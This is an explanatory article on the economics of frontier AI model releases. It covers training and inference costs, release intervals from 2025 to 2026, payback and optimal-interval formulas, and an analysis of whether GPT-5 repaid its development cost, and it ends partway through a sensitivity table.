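# When frequent frontier AI model releases pay back their cost, and when they do not

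## What a frontier model costs, what it earns and how often new ones appear

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the best general capability available when it goes on sale. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) build most of them, with several Chinese companies some months behind. Each model costs a great deal before it earns anything. Customers then pay to use it until something better comes along, which is often the same company's next model. New flagships now appear every couple of months, and people who follow the industry disagree over whether a model has time to repay its cost. The answer depends on how companies build, price and account for their models, and on how often new ones actually appear.

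### Tokens, training and inference

Language models process text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and companies charge by the million tokens. Output, the text the model produces, costs more than input, the text the customer sends. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading public model in late 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, while Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest in the range, starts at $0.10 and $0.50, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. A job with 100,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens therefore costs $1.20 on Fable and as little as 1.5 cents on Haiku. Many current models also write long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for those tokens as output.

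Software developers buy tokens this way, through an API (a connection that lets a customer's own program call the model). Most other people pay a flat monthly fee or nothing, and the company bears the cost of their use up to a limit. The most expensive ChatGPT plan for individuals, which OpenAI introduced in September 2026, costs $500 a month, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

Developers train a frontier model in two stages before selling it. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. Post-training, which usually costs much less, trains the resulting base model further on worked examples, people's judgements of its answers and problems with checkable solutions. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference.

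Training is a fixed cost, meaning it stays the same however many customers the model attracts. It is also a sunk cost, because withdrawing the model does not recover the money. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing hardware, according to the research institute Epoch AI, so they have few chips to resell after a disappointing run. Inference costs rise roughly in proportion to usage, because every answer uses chip time. Once a model exists, its maker gains by selling it at any price above the cost of inference, and the total surplus over the months of sales has to repay the cost of the release.

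### Two margins and an accounting rule

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, most of which is inference. Operating margin is the share left after all running costs, including research and salaries. Suppose a company sells $10 billion of AI services in a year and spends $4 billion running the models. Its gross margin is 60 percent. If it also spends $8 billion on research, staff and marketing, it loses $2 billion, and its operating margin is minus 20 percent.

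Gross margins are hard to compare because firms differ over whether to include the computing that free users consume or the cut that cloud partners take. The blogger Nicolas (2026) notes in *The moat is moot* that, for this reason, readings of the gross margin in Anthropic's 2026 prospectus range from 65 to 85 percent.

The accounting treatment of research matters even more. A company that builds a factory spreads the cost over the factory's life, but American accounting rules normally require it to charge research to the year in which it spends the money. A training run that ends in December counts in full against that year's profit, though all the revenue from the model arrives later. When spending multiplies from one year to the next, each year's accounts subtract the cost of a new and much larger model from the sales of an older, cheaper one. A company in that position can report heavy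 losses whether every model it has sold has earned back its cost or none has, and an outsider cannot tell which from the yearly total alone.

### Where the development money goes

The best-known breakdown of a frontier company's computing costs is Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch based it on press reports of documents that investors had seen that September, so the last quarter of the year is a projection. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research computing. OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years", contrary to usual practice, so Epoch assumed two years and doubled it, which brings training and research together to about $5 billion. With revenue of about $3.7 billion, the inference cost implies a gross margin of about half.

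Epoch then estimated how much of the $5 billion had gone into the final training runs, which directly produced the models OpenAI released. It estimated that GPT-4.5, the most expensive of them, was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Round numbers within those ranges (60,000 chips, 120 days, $2) give about $350 million. The lowest figures give $130 million and the highest give $1.2 billion. For the other models, Epoch instead estimated the number of calculations and converted that into a rental cost.

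The final training runs together cost about $500 million, a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research and training computing that year. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, testing ideas before committing to a big run, and models that were never released.

Data from one company in one year is limited evidence. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026) repeated the analysis for both companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They matched each company's reported spending to the models it released about a quarter later, since a company pays for a model some months before launching it.

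| Company | Period of spending | Research and training compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Final training runs were a minority of spending at all three firms, but the evidence that companies following the leaders spend a larger share on them is weak. Such companies should need fewer experiments because they can see what already works. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's does not. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which accounts for about 40 percent of its training cost on a very uncertain estimate. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to about 12 percent.

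Staff pay is also a large part of a frontier model's cost. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the full cost of developing four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, from first experiments to publication. Researchers' pay, including company shares, made up 29 to 49 percent of the total, hardware 47 to 67 percent, and electricity the small remainder.

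A model's cost can reasonably be counted in several ways, and the totals differ widely. GPT-4.5 would need to earn a few hundred million dollars to cover its final training run alone, and several times that to also cover a share of OpenAI's experiments and salaries. There is no natural way to divide that shared spending among models, because an experiment that rules out a bad design helps every later model too, and OpenAI would have paid for many of those experiments whichever model it launched.

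Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of a frontier model's final training run, counting chip use and electricity, had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. At cloud rental prices, the cost had grown 2.6 times a year and was about twice as high. If the trend continued, the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

The newest figures cover all computing, including inference, so they are only a loose guide to training costs. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. That spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. OpenAI has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on computing in 2026. The two companies' combined annualised revenue (the current rate of sales, extended over a year) rose from $30 billion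 at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI (2026).

### What a new name can mean

A company can put a new name or number on very different amounts of work. The most expensive kind of release is a new base model, which requires a fresh pretraining run. GPT-4.5 was one, and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, is very probably another. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits the model to years of research and large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described it to reporters as a "generational leap", according to Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

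A company can also take a base model it already owns and post-train it again. Epoch assumed that OpenAI's early reasoning models, such as o1, were built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and that the extra training took between 1 and 30 percent as much computing as the base model. These releases are cheap only because an earlier release has already covered the cost of pretraining, or was expected to. Denain and Wu count the base model's computing once, however many products come out of it. Anyone calculating payback model by model has to decide which model's costs include the pretraining.

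Distillation makes a smaller model by training it on the output of a larger one. The small model keeps much of the skill and costs far less to run. Google began offering customers early access to a distillation service in May 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Companies can also distill a competitor's model, and Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. Developers often release smaller models alongside a flagship. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduces the flagship Sol together with Terra, which offers competitive performance at half the price of the older GPT-5.5, and Luna, which is cheaper still. Outsiders can rarely tell which small models were distilled and which had their own pretraining run.

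A model released under a new name may differ from an existing one in little more than price or speed. OpenAI's o3-pro, released in June 2025, used the same underlying model as o3 but ran longer on each question, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI also changes models without giving them a new version number. In January and February 2026 it adjusted how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned by default, and in May it changed the style of GPT-5.5 Instant.

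A customer cannot tell from a model's version number, name or price whether OpenAI paid for a new pretraining run. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less computing than GPT-4.5's. GPT-5 was probably more expensive once experiments are included, since OpenAI's research and training computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Sol was the flagship of the GPT-5.6 series, but a few months later it was the efficient everyday model below Astra in the GPT-6 series. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at 20 percent less per token than GPT-6 Astra, with better results on several tests, as Newsroom America reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

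### Release dates from August 2025 to December 2026

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's release notes and Google's developer changelog. Each date is when the model went on general sale, so GPT-5.6 Sol is listed under 9 July, although a limited preview began two weeks earlier. The list leaves out cheaper models from the same companies, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and models open only to vetted customers. Two entries are borderline. GPT-5.3-Codex was mainly a coding model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from the middle of Anthropic's range, though Anthropic advertised it as the best in the world for coding and agents.

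| Company | Model | Released | Days since the company's previous entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
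| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 55 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 56 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 12 |
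| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 84 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 69 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 18 November 2025 | |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 19 February 2026 | |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | by 3 December 2026 | |

Nicolas puts the median release cycle of Anthropic and OpenAI at eight weeks. The sixteen gaps between releases in the table also have a median of eight weeks (56 days). OpenAI's median is the same, and Anthropic's is about nine weeks.

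That agreement depends on what counts as a flagship. Without GPT-5.3-Codex and Sonnet 4.5, the median gap rises to about ten weeks. Anthropic's notes list eleven model launches between September 2025 and September 2026, including small models, and counting all of them lowers the median to about a month. Eight weeks is a fair middle figure, but the gaps range from 12 days to 97, and a model is not always on sale for the whole gap. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 three days after launching it and restored it on 1 July, so the model was unavailable for nearly three of the twelve weeks before Fable 5.1 launched.

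Google's entries give no gaps between releases because its leading model is harder to identify. Google updates its cheaper Flash line more often than its Pro line. The copy of Google's developer documentation that Tech Dev Notes (2026) made on 26 June includes Gemini 3.5 Flash, but the newest Pro model it lists is a preview of 3.1. Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July, and by 8 October it had released 3.7 Flash and replaced it with 3.8.

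A model can stay on sale after a newer one replaces it as the company's top model. OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT on 14 October 2026, almost six months after its launch, but left it on sale to developers, according to the copy of the company's notes in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. Google, by contrast, will send all requests for Argon to Carbon at the same price per token from 15 December 2026, nine weeks after Argon's release, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

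Anthony Segreto's *The Release Clock* reports much shorter intervals because it pools the flagship releases of seven companies. The average gap between them fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 days in the first half of 2026. This agrees with the table, since seven companies that each release every eight weeks would together produce one flagship every eight days. For payback, a company's own gap is the time before it replaces its model, and the pooled gap is how often customers have a new reason to switch.

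The pace of releases also no longer seems to be quickening. The investor Tomasz Tunguz found no upward trend in the major companies' monthly releases after November 2025, and the 2026 gaps in the table show none either. He also found that the median wait between large improvements in the best available model was about three and a half months, counting an improvement as large if it added three or more points on a widely used index of test scores. Segreto counted 23 flagship releases in the first half of 2026. At Tunguz's rate, about two of them would have improved on the best available model by that much.

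## How long a model must sell before it repays its cost

Whether eight weeks as a company's leading model is long enough to repay a release depends on what the release cost and how much profit it makes each month. The big AI companies don't publish either figure for individual models, so the examples below use invented round numbers for an imaginary company.

### The payback period

The release cost is everything the company spent to bring out one release that it would not have spent without it. Dividing it by the model's monthly gross profit gives the payback period:

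payback period = release cost ÷ (monthly revenue × gross margin)

Suppose a release costs $2 billion and the model brings in $1 billion of revenue a month at a gross margin of 50 percent. Gross profit is then $0.5 billion a month, and the release pays for itself in four months. At a 30 percent margin, the same sales take nearly seven months to repay the cost. People put Anthropic's margin anywhere from 65 to 85 percent, and across that range the payback time would fall from 3.1 months to 2.4.

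A model that cost $2 billion and earns $0.5 billion in gross profit a month repays its cost in four months if sales stay steady, but they rarely do. If gross profit starts at $0.5 billion and falls by a fifth every month, the company recovers the $2 billion only during the eighth month. If profit falls by a quarter or more every month, the company never recovers the full cost.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, estimated what a typical frontier model version earns over its whole life. They used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from nearly every major company, to follow each version's share of spending as it aged. If total spending on AI models grows between 2.7 and 4.5 times a year, roughly as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues have grown, a typical version earns the equivalent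 of about six to eight months of sales at the rate it had reached four weeks after launch. If total spending did not grow, it would earn less than five months of sales at that rate.

At a gross margin of 60 percent, a version therefore covers its cost only if its annualized early sales are 2.6 to 3.1 times that cost. A $2 billion release would need monthly revenue of roughly $430 million to $520 million by the fourth week. Large firms on negotiated contracts probably leave a model more slowly than OpenRouter's customers, who can switch by changing one line in a program, so a model sold mainly to large firms would need less early revenue.

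### Extra profit against extra cost

The payback period counts all of the new model's sales, including those the company would have made anyway with the old one. A company deciding whether to release a model should ask whether the extra profit from releasing it would exceed the cost.

Suppose the imaginary company would make $1.5 billion of gross profit a month with a new model and $1.2 billion if it kept selling the old one. The release adds $0.3 billion a month, or $1.8 billion over six months, but costs $2 billion, so the company loses $0.2 billion. Yet if every customer moves to the new model, that model earns $9 billion of gross profit in the same six months, and the simple formula gives a payback time of about six weeks.

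If a rival has just launched something better and customers would otherwise leave, gross profit without the release would average $0.9 billion a month. The same release, at the same cost, then adds $3.6 billion in gross profit and leaves the company $1.6 billion better off, even though its sales are the same in both cases. The release breaks even if gross profit without it would have averaged about $1.17 billion a month. A small change in that figure can change whether the release pays back its cost, but nobody can observe the figure because the company did release the model.

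Outsiders therefore fall back on payback calculations. For example, *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) compares OpenAI's gross profit while GPT-5 was its flagship model with its earlier research spending. The company's own staff can make better estimates because they see how many customers cancel when a rival launches a model, but they are still guessing.

The test's answer also depends on when it is applied. Before training starts, the company can still avoid the whole $2 billion cost. Suppose it has since spent $1.8 billion, leaving only $0.2 billion for safety testing and launch. If the release would bring in an extra $1.8 billion of profit, going ahead is now easily justified, although the company would have done better never to start. Some releases that lose money overall will reach customers for this reason, and their launch is not evidence that the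 company expected a profit when it began.

### Sales that a company takes from itself

Cannibalisation is the loss of sales from a company's older models to its new one. The economist Kenneth Arrow explained why this should make an established seller less keen to innovate in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He compared the value of an invention that lowers production costs in a competitive industry with its value under a monopoly.

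In the competitive industry, price equals cost and no producer makes a profit. An inventor licenses the new method to the producers for a royalty and, if the saving is large enough, collects as much as a monopolist using the method would earn, which Arrow labelled P′. Under the monopoly, only the existing firm can invent, and it already earns a profit P. The invention raises its profit to P′, so it gains P′ − P. The invention, buyers and costs are the same in both cases, but the monopolist has less reason to pay for the invention because part of the reward replaces profit it already had. Economists now usually call this the replacement effect. Arrow also showed that the monopolist's disadvantage is proportionally greatest for minor inventions.

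The imaginary company is in the monopolist's position because its new model raises gross profit from $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion a month, a gain of only $0.3 billion. A newcomer with no earlier model to displace would gain the full $1.5 billion if it could win the same customers.

Arrow's monopolist is safe from challengers, though. Arrow considered a temporary lead that other firms can end with their own innovations closer to competition than to monopoly, and that describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google well. An AI company that holds back a new model to protect sales of the old one will probably lose many of those sales to a rival, so it would lose much of the old model's profit anyway.

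*Product Innovation Incentives*, a reply to Arrow, questions whether his ranking holds for new products as well as cheaper processes. It compares a firm that sells both the old and the new product with a firm whose rival sells the old one. In one of its cases, the firm that sells both gains more from innovating whenever the new product is better. A likely reason is that a single owner can keep the old product from undercutting the new one on price.

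Zhang and colleagues used OpenRouter data to trace where a frontier version's share went in its first year on sale, which gives some idea of how much cannibalisation matters for AI models. Newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of the loss, and the maker's own newer versions took 10 to 14 percent. That estimate assumes that a new version draws customers from all existing models in proportion to their size. When the researchers allowed for customers who prefer to stay with the same company, the maker's own versions took about a third and rivals took 79 percent. These add up to more than 100 percent because the calculation also credits the ageing version with some offsetting gains.

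Cases where one company dominated differ from the average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounted for more than 80 percent of spending on OpenRouter in early 2025. It lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of Anthropic launching its successor, though rivals launched comparable models in the same weeks. A company that has most of the customers has few left to win, so it sells its new model mainly to existing customers.

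Cannibalisation is probably higher in subscriptions than marketplace data can show. When a company makes a new model the default in its own app, nearly all the old model's use moves over at once, but subscribers keep paying the same monthly fee. The release earns extra money only from people who would otherwise have cancelled, who join because of it, or who upgrade to a more expensive plan.

### The best interval between releases

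A company also has to choose how often to release a new model. If it releases too often, it keeps paying the release cost, and if it waits too long, it sells an ageing model. A short formula describes this trade-off.

Let g be the company's monthly gross profit just after a release, d the amount by which that monthly profit falls with each month the model ages, F the release cost and T the number of months between releases. Without ageing, the company would earn gT between one release and the next. The loss from ageing starts at zero and reaches dT a month by the end, so it averages dT/2 a month over the T months, and dT²/2 in total. Subtracting that loss and one release cost, then dividing by T, gives

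average monthly profit = g − dT/2 − F/T

A longer interval increases the ageing loss, dT/2, and spreads the release cost, F/T, more thinly. The average is highest where its rate of change with T, which is −d/2 + F/T², equals zero. That happens at

T = √(2F/d)

Ford W. Harris found the same square-root formula in 1913 for a firm deciding how much stock to order at a time, when frequent orders add fees and large orders add storage costs. By the same formula, the best time to release the next model is when the total profit lost to ageing since the last launch equals the cost of a release.

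If g = 2, d = 0.25 and F = 2, all in billions of dollars, the best interval is √16, or four months, and the company earns an average of $1 billion a month. The table also gives results for a release costing $0.5 billion.

| Months between releases | Lost to ageing, per month | $2 billion release cost, per month | Average monthly profit, $2 billion release | Average monthly profit, $0.5 billion release |
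|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 2.00 | −0.13 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 | **1.50** |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.46 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **1.00** | 1.38 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 1.17 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

Releasing every three months instead of the best interval of four gives up about 4 percent of the profit, and releasing every five gives up less than 3 percent. Releasing every two months or every eight gives up a quarter of it. The best interval is proportional to the square root of the release cost, so that cost would have to fall from $2 billion to $0.5 billion to shorten the best interval from four months to two.

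By the same formula, a two-month interval is best when a release costs twice the amount by which monthly profit falls each month. For a $2 billion release, monthly profit would have to fall by $1 billion each month as the model ages. A company that starts at $2 billion a month would then earn nothing on average, even at this best interval. Faster ageing shortens the best interval and reduces average profit, and past a certain point no interval is profitable.

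However, companies do not pay the full price of a new base model every two months. Research on factory equipment offers a way to account for the cheaper releases in between. *Combined Overhaul and Replacement Policies for Deteriorating Equipment* (Roll and Sachish, 1978) studies machines that cost more to run as they age. The owner can replace a machine, which resets its running costs, or overhaul it, which is much cheaper and undoes part of the ageing. In the paper's example, a replacement costs 70,000 and an overhaul 5,000. Without overhauls, the best plan is to replace the machine every 4.2 years. With three evenly spaced overhauls, it is to replace it every 5.8 years, and the average yearly cost falls by about a tenth.

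In the same way, a company can do further post-training on a base model between pretraining runs. Suppose each update costs the imaginary company $0.2 billion and recovers half of the profit lost to ageing since the previous release. Roll and Sachish's method then gives a new base model every 5.4 months with two updates in between, and average profit rises from $1 billion to $1.11 billion a month. Customers would see a new version about every 54 days. The numbers are invented, so the closeness to the actual eight weeks between releases is a coincidence, but the example shows how a launch every two months can be the most profitable plan for a company whose base models need four months or more to repay their cost.

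### Published models of upgrade timing

Business researchers have studied the same choice for computer chips and other electronics. In *The Optimal Pace of Product Updates*, Druehl, Schmidt and Souza (2004) modeled how often a firm such as Intel should launch a new generation. In their model, each generation gradually spreads through the market and replaces the one before, while its profit margin shrinks month by month. Development costs more if the firm rushes or takes too long. They computed the best interval for 2,187 combinations of values for seven conditions.

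Faster market growth, faster-shrinking margins and quicker adoption by customers all shortened the best interval, while a higher development cost lengthened it. Similarly, in the imaginary company's formula, faster ageing shortens the best interval and a higher release cost lengthens it. In Carrillo's model, by contrast, faster-shrinking margins slowed launches unless a new product's starting revenue rose to compensate. In 74 of the combinations that Druehl and colleagues tried, the firm did best never to launch a second generation. All 74 had slow adoption, and 77 percent had the fastest-shrinking margins, which fits the point that ageing can become too quick for any interval to pay.

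Their best intervals between launches ran from 8 months to more than five years, with a median of about 20 months. Even the shortest is about four times the current gap between AI flagships. In the steepest decline they tried, margin fell 5 percent a month. On OpenRouter, a typical frontier version loses half its share of spending in twelve weeks, or more than a fifth a month. Margin and market share are different quantities, but the difference in speed is large enough to explain much of why AI companies launch faster than chip makers did.

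Zhang and colleagues include a model of release timing written for AI. In it, a company's research improves steadily, but customers see the improvement only when the company releases a new version, which costs a fixed amount for evaluation, safety work and setting up the service. A slightly better version attracts few extra customers and a clearly better one attracts many, but the gain levels off as the company runs out of customers to win. The company therefore waits to launch until its unreleased model is better than the one on sale by a certain margin. It waits longer when the fixed cost is higher.

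### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that every release restores profit to the same level g, however soon it follows the last. In practice, a model launched after one month would be a smaller improvement than one launched after four, and would restore less profit. Allowing for this lengthens the best interval between releases.

Growth shortens the best interval between releases, provided that only new models capture the growth, as Druehl and colleagues assumed. Suppose the profit available to a new model rises by $0.1 billion a month. The profit gap between an ageing model and a new one then widens by $0.35 billion a month instead of $0.25 billion, and the best interval drops from 4 months to 3.4. Release costs are growing too. If they rise 2.4-fold a year, as Cottier and colleagues estimated for final training runs, while profits and the losses from ageing triple along with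 revenue, the best interval shortens by about a tenth each year.

Discounting, which values money received later at less than money received now, makes a company slightly more willing to put off a release. Roll and Sachish found that a 10 percent yearly discount rate lengthened the best replacement cycle by at most about a tenth in their example, where cycles lasted over five years. The effect would be even smaller for cycles of a few months.

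Shared research spending does not change the best release interval if it stays the same whatever the company releases. If the imaginary company spends $1.2 billion a month on such research, it should still release every four months, but it now loses $0.2 billion a month. A company can therefore lose money overall even if every release passes the extra-profit test.

Some of the money counted as the cost of a release also helps later releases. Sevilla and colleagues expect the research behind GPT-5 to carry over into models such as GPT-6. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability a company carries forward loses 40 to 50 percent of its value in a year, while the version itself loses 96 percent. If the imaginary company would have spent half of its $2 billion anyway on work that later models need, the true release cost is $1 billion and the best interval is 2.8 months. Zhang and colleagues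 point out that no developer discloses how its spending divides between individual versions and capability it carries forward.

Scarce computing power usually lengthens the best interval between releases. Chips used for training cannot serve customers at the same time. If the company has to turn customers away, the cost of a training run is the profit those chips would have earned, which can be far more than their rental price. If that doubles the release cost to $4 billion, the best interval becomes 5.7 months. Druehl and colleagues leave out this problem by assuming that the firm can always supply its whole market. A new model that is cheaper to run than the old one is an exception, because it frees chips to serve more customers and gives the company a reason to release it sooner.

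Rivals affect the formula only through d, which rises when they launch a better model. The formula treats d as fixed, but a company's own launches make its rivals' models outdated sooner and prompt those rivals to launch in turn, so in practice each company's choice of interval depends on its rivals' choices.

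## The view that models are replaced before they pay back

People who think that frontier models lose money argue that a company cannot choose when a rival will overtake its model, so it has to earn the cost back quickly or risk never earning it back. Sevilla and colleagues compare a frontier model to infrastructure that loses its value very fast. A railway also costs a great deal to build, but its owner has decades to collect fares, while a model's owner has only until customers move to a rival's product or to the owner's next model.

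A model does not wear out. GPT-5 could do everything in December 2025 that it could do in August, but by then customers could buy Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was arguably better.

### What OpenAI earned while GPT-5 was its flagship

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, have suggested that each model earns back its own development cost. Sevilla and colleagues, working with the newsletter Exponential View, checked this for GPT-5 in January 2026 and revised their figures on 6 March. They chose OpenAI because the press had reported more about its finances than about any other company's.

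OpenAI does not publish sales by model, so they counted everything it sold while GPT-5 was the flagship, from 7 August to 11 December 2025, when GPT-5.2 came out. This "GPT-5 bundle" includes ChatGPT subscriptions, the API and older models such as GPT-4o. They included GPT-5.1 in the bundle but treated GPT-5.2 as a new product because it may have a different base model. Its training data ends at a different date, and OpenAI reportedly built it on a new architecture.

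OpenAI's revenue first passed $1 billion a month in July 2025 and was about $1.7 billion a month by the end of the year. If it grew at a steady percentage rate between those points, it averaged nearly $1.5 billion a month over GPT-5's four months, or about $6 billion in total. Half-year figures give a similar result. *OpenAI's First Half Results* (Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg, 2025) reports revenue of about $4.3 billion for the first half of 2025, and revenue for the whole year was $13.07 billion, which leaves about $8.8 billion for the second half. Spread evenly over the half-year, that comes to $6.1 billion for GPT-5's 127 days.

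They estimated the cost of inference from a press report that OpenAI's gross margin in 2025 was 33 percent. On revenue of $13.1 billion, that implies about $8.8 billion spent on running models. They assumed that this cost rose in step with revenue, which puts $4.1 billion of it in GPT-5's four months, and added $0.2 billion for servers and networking. That left a gross profit of just under $2 billion, a margin of about 30 percent. When they recalculated the margin many times with different plausible inputs, 90 percent of the results fell between 25 and 45 percent. Because the 30 percent is OpenAI's reported average for the year, slightly adjusted, it does not measure how profitable GPT-5 was compared with the older models on sale beside it.

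The March revision raised the estimate of inference costs, which lowered the gross margin, and cut the estimate for sales and marketing. Press reports had put marketing at $2 billion for the first half of 2025, compared with $300 million for all of 2024. Sevilla and colleagues concluded that the $2 billion included computing for free users, which their inference estimate already covered. They removed it and put the rest of marketing at $0.5 billion for the period. After another $1.2 billion for staff, offices and lawyers, OpenAI roughly broke even before paying for research.

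### The payback calculation

Sevilla and colleagues estimated that OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research in 2025, including $8.3 billion on computing, $4.6 billion on staff and about $1 billion on training data. They counted as GPT-5's share all of OpenAI's research spending between 16 April, when it released its earlier reasoning model o3, and GPT-5's launch on 7 August, which came to about $5 billion.

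A gross profit of $2 billion over four months is $0.5 billion a month. At that rate OpenAI would have needed ten months to earn $5 billion, but GPT-5 was its flagship for only four. Payback would have taken about seven months at the high end of the study's margin range and thirteen at the low end. With the same revenue, GPT-5 would have needed a margin of about 83 percent to repay the $5 billion within four months. At 85 percent, the highest reading of Anthropic's margin in 2026, payback takes just under four months. Four months can therefore be too short to recover a model's cost at 2025's margins but long enough at much higher ones.

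In June 2026, Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer and one of the industry's harshest critics, received a leaked copy of OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025. He published the main lines in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron 2026), and the Financial Times verified them. The study's revenue figure was right, but its research figure was too low, since OpenAI spent $19.18 billion. In the accounts, the direct cost of serving customers is $7.5 billion, compared with $8.8 billion in the study, which gives a gross margin of 43 percent for the year. Part of that difference is probably computing for free users, which OpenAI records as marketing.

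Sevilla and colleagues also appear to have assigned too much of the year's research spending to the months before GPT-5's launch. They assigned 35 percent, assuming that spending grew 2.3-fold over the year. But those 113 days are only 31 percent of the year, and two thirds of them fall in the first half, when spending was lower. On the same assumption, the share should be about 29 percent, which would cut the $5 billion to $4.3 billion. Using the audited total raises the figure to about $5.5 billion, so the two corrections nearly cancel. Payback then takes about nine months at a 43 percent margin and eleven at 33 percent.

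### Which costs belong to GPT-5

The weakest part of the calculation is that it charges GPT-5 with all of OpenAI's research over those months, although some of that research will also serve later models. Sevilla and colleagues admit that any division is arbitrary. They also left out costs that arguably belong to GPT-5, such as the work on o1 and o3, which probably helped OpenAI develop GPT-5's reasoning, and the development of GPT-5.1, much of which probably took place after GPT-5 went on sale.

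By the study's figures, GPT-5 repaid its cost within four months if skipping the model would have saved OpenAI at most about 40 percent of the $5 billion. Nobody outside the company knows whether it would have. Counting only the final training run gives a far shorter payback. That run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, so it probably cost a few hundred million dollars at most, less than one month of OpenAI's gross profit in late 2025.

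The income estimate has the opposite problem, because the study counts all of OpenAI's sales as income from GPT-5. OpenAI was already taking in $1 billion a month before the launch. If revenue would have stayed at that level without GPT-5, the model added only about $2 billion of revenue and $0.6 billion of gross profit in four months. It added more if customers would otherwise have left for rivals.

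The way a company accounts for free users also makes a large difference. OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, about $4.5 billion of it for paying users, according to press reports that the study cites. If a company gives away its product mainly to win subscribers, it can reasonably count inference for free users as advertising. Doing so nearly doubles OpenAI's gross profit and makes GPT-5 appear to pay back faster, but OpenAI still spends the same amount.

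Sevilla and colleagues also left out OpenAI's agreement to give Microsoft, a major investor and its main supplier of computing, about 20 percent of its revenue. They regard this as dividing profit between two companies, which has little to do with what a model costs to run. The full 20 percent would have taken $1.2 billion of the $2 billion in gross profit. But Microsoft also sends OpenAI 20 percent of what it earns from selling OpenAI's models, so the net payment is smaller. It was $455 million in the first half of 2025, according to documents that Zitron describes in *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share*, or about 11 percent of OpenAI's reported revenue.

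The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row, which uses both the margin and the research total from the audited accounts.

| Assumption | Development cost | Gross profit per month | Payback period |
|---|---|---|---|
| The study's round figures | $5 billion | $0.50 billion | 10 months |
| Gross margin of 25 percent | $5 billion | $0.38 billion | 13 months |
| Gross margin of 45 percent | $5 billion | $0.68 billion | 7 months |
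| Gross margin of 85 percent | $5 billion | $1.28 billion | 4 months |
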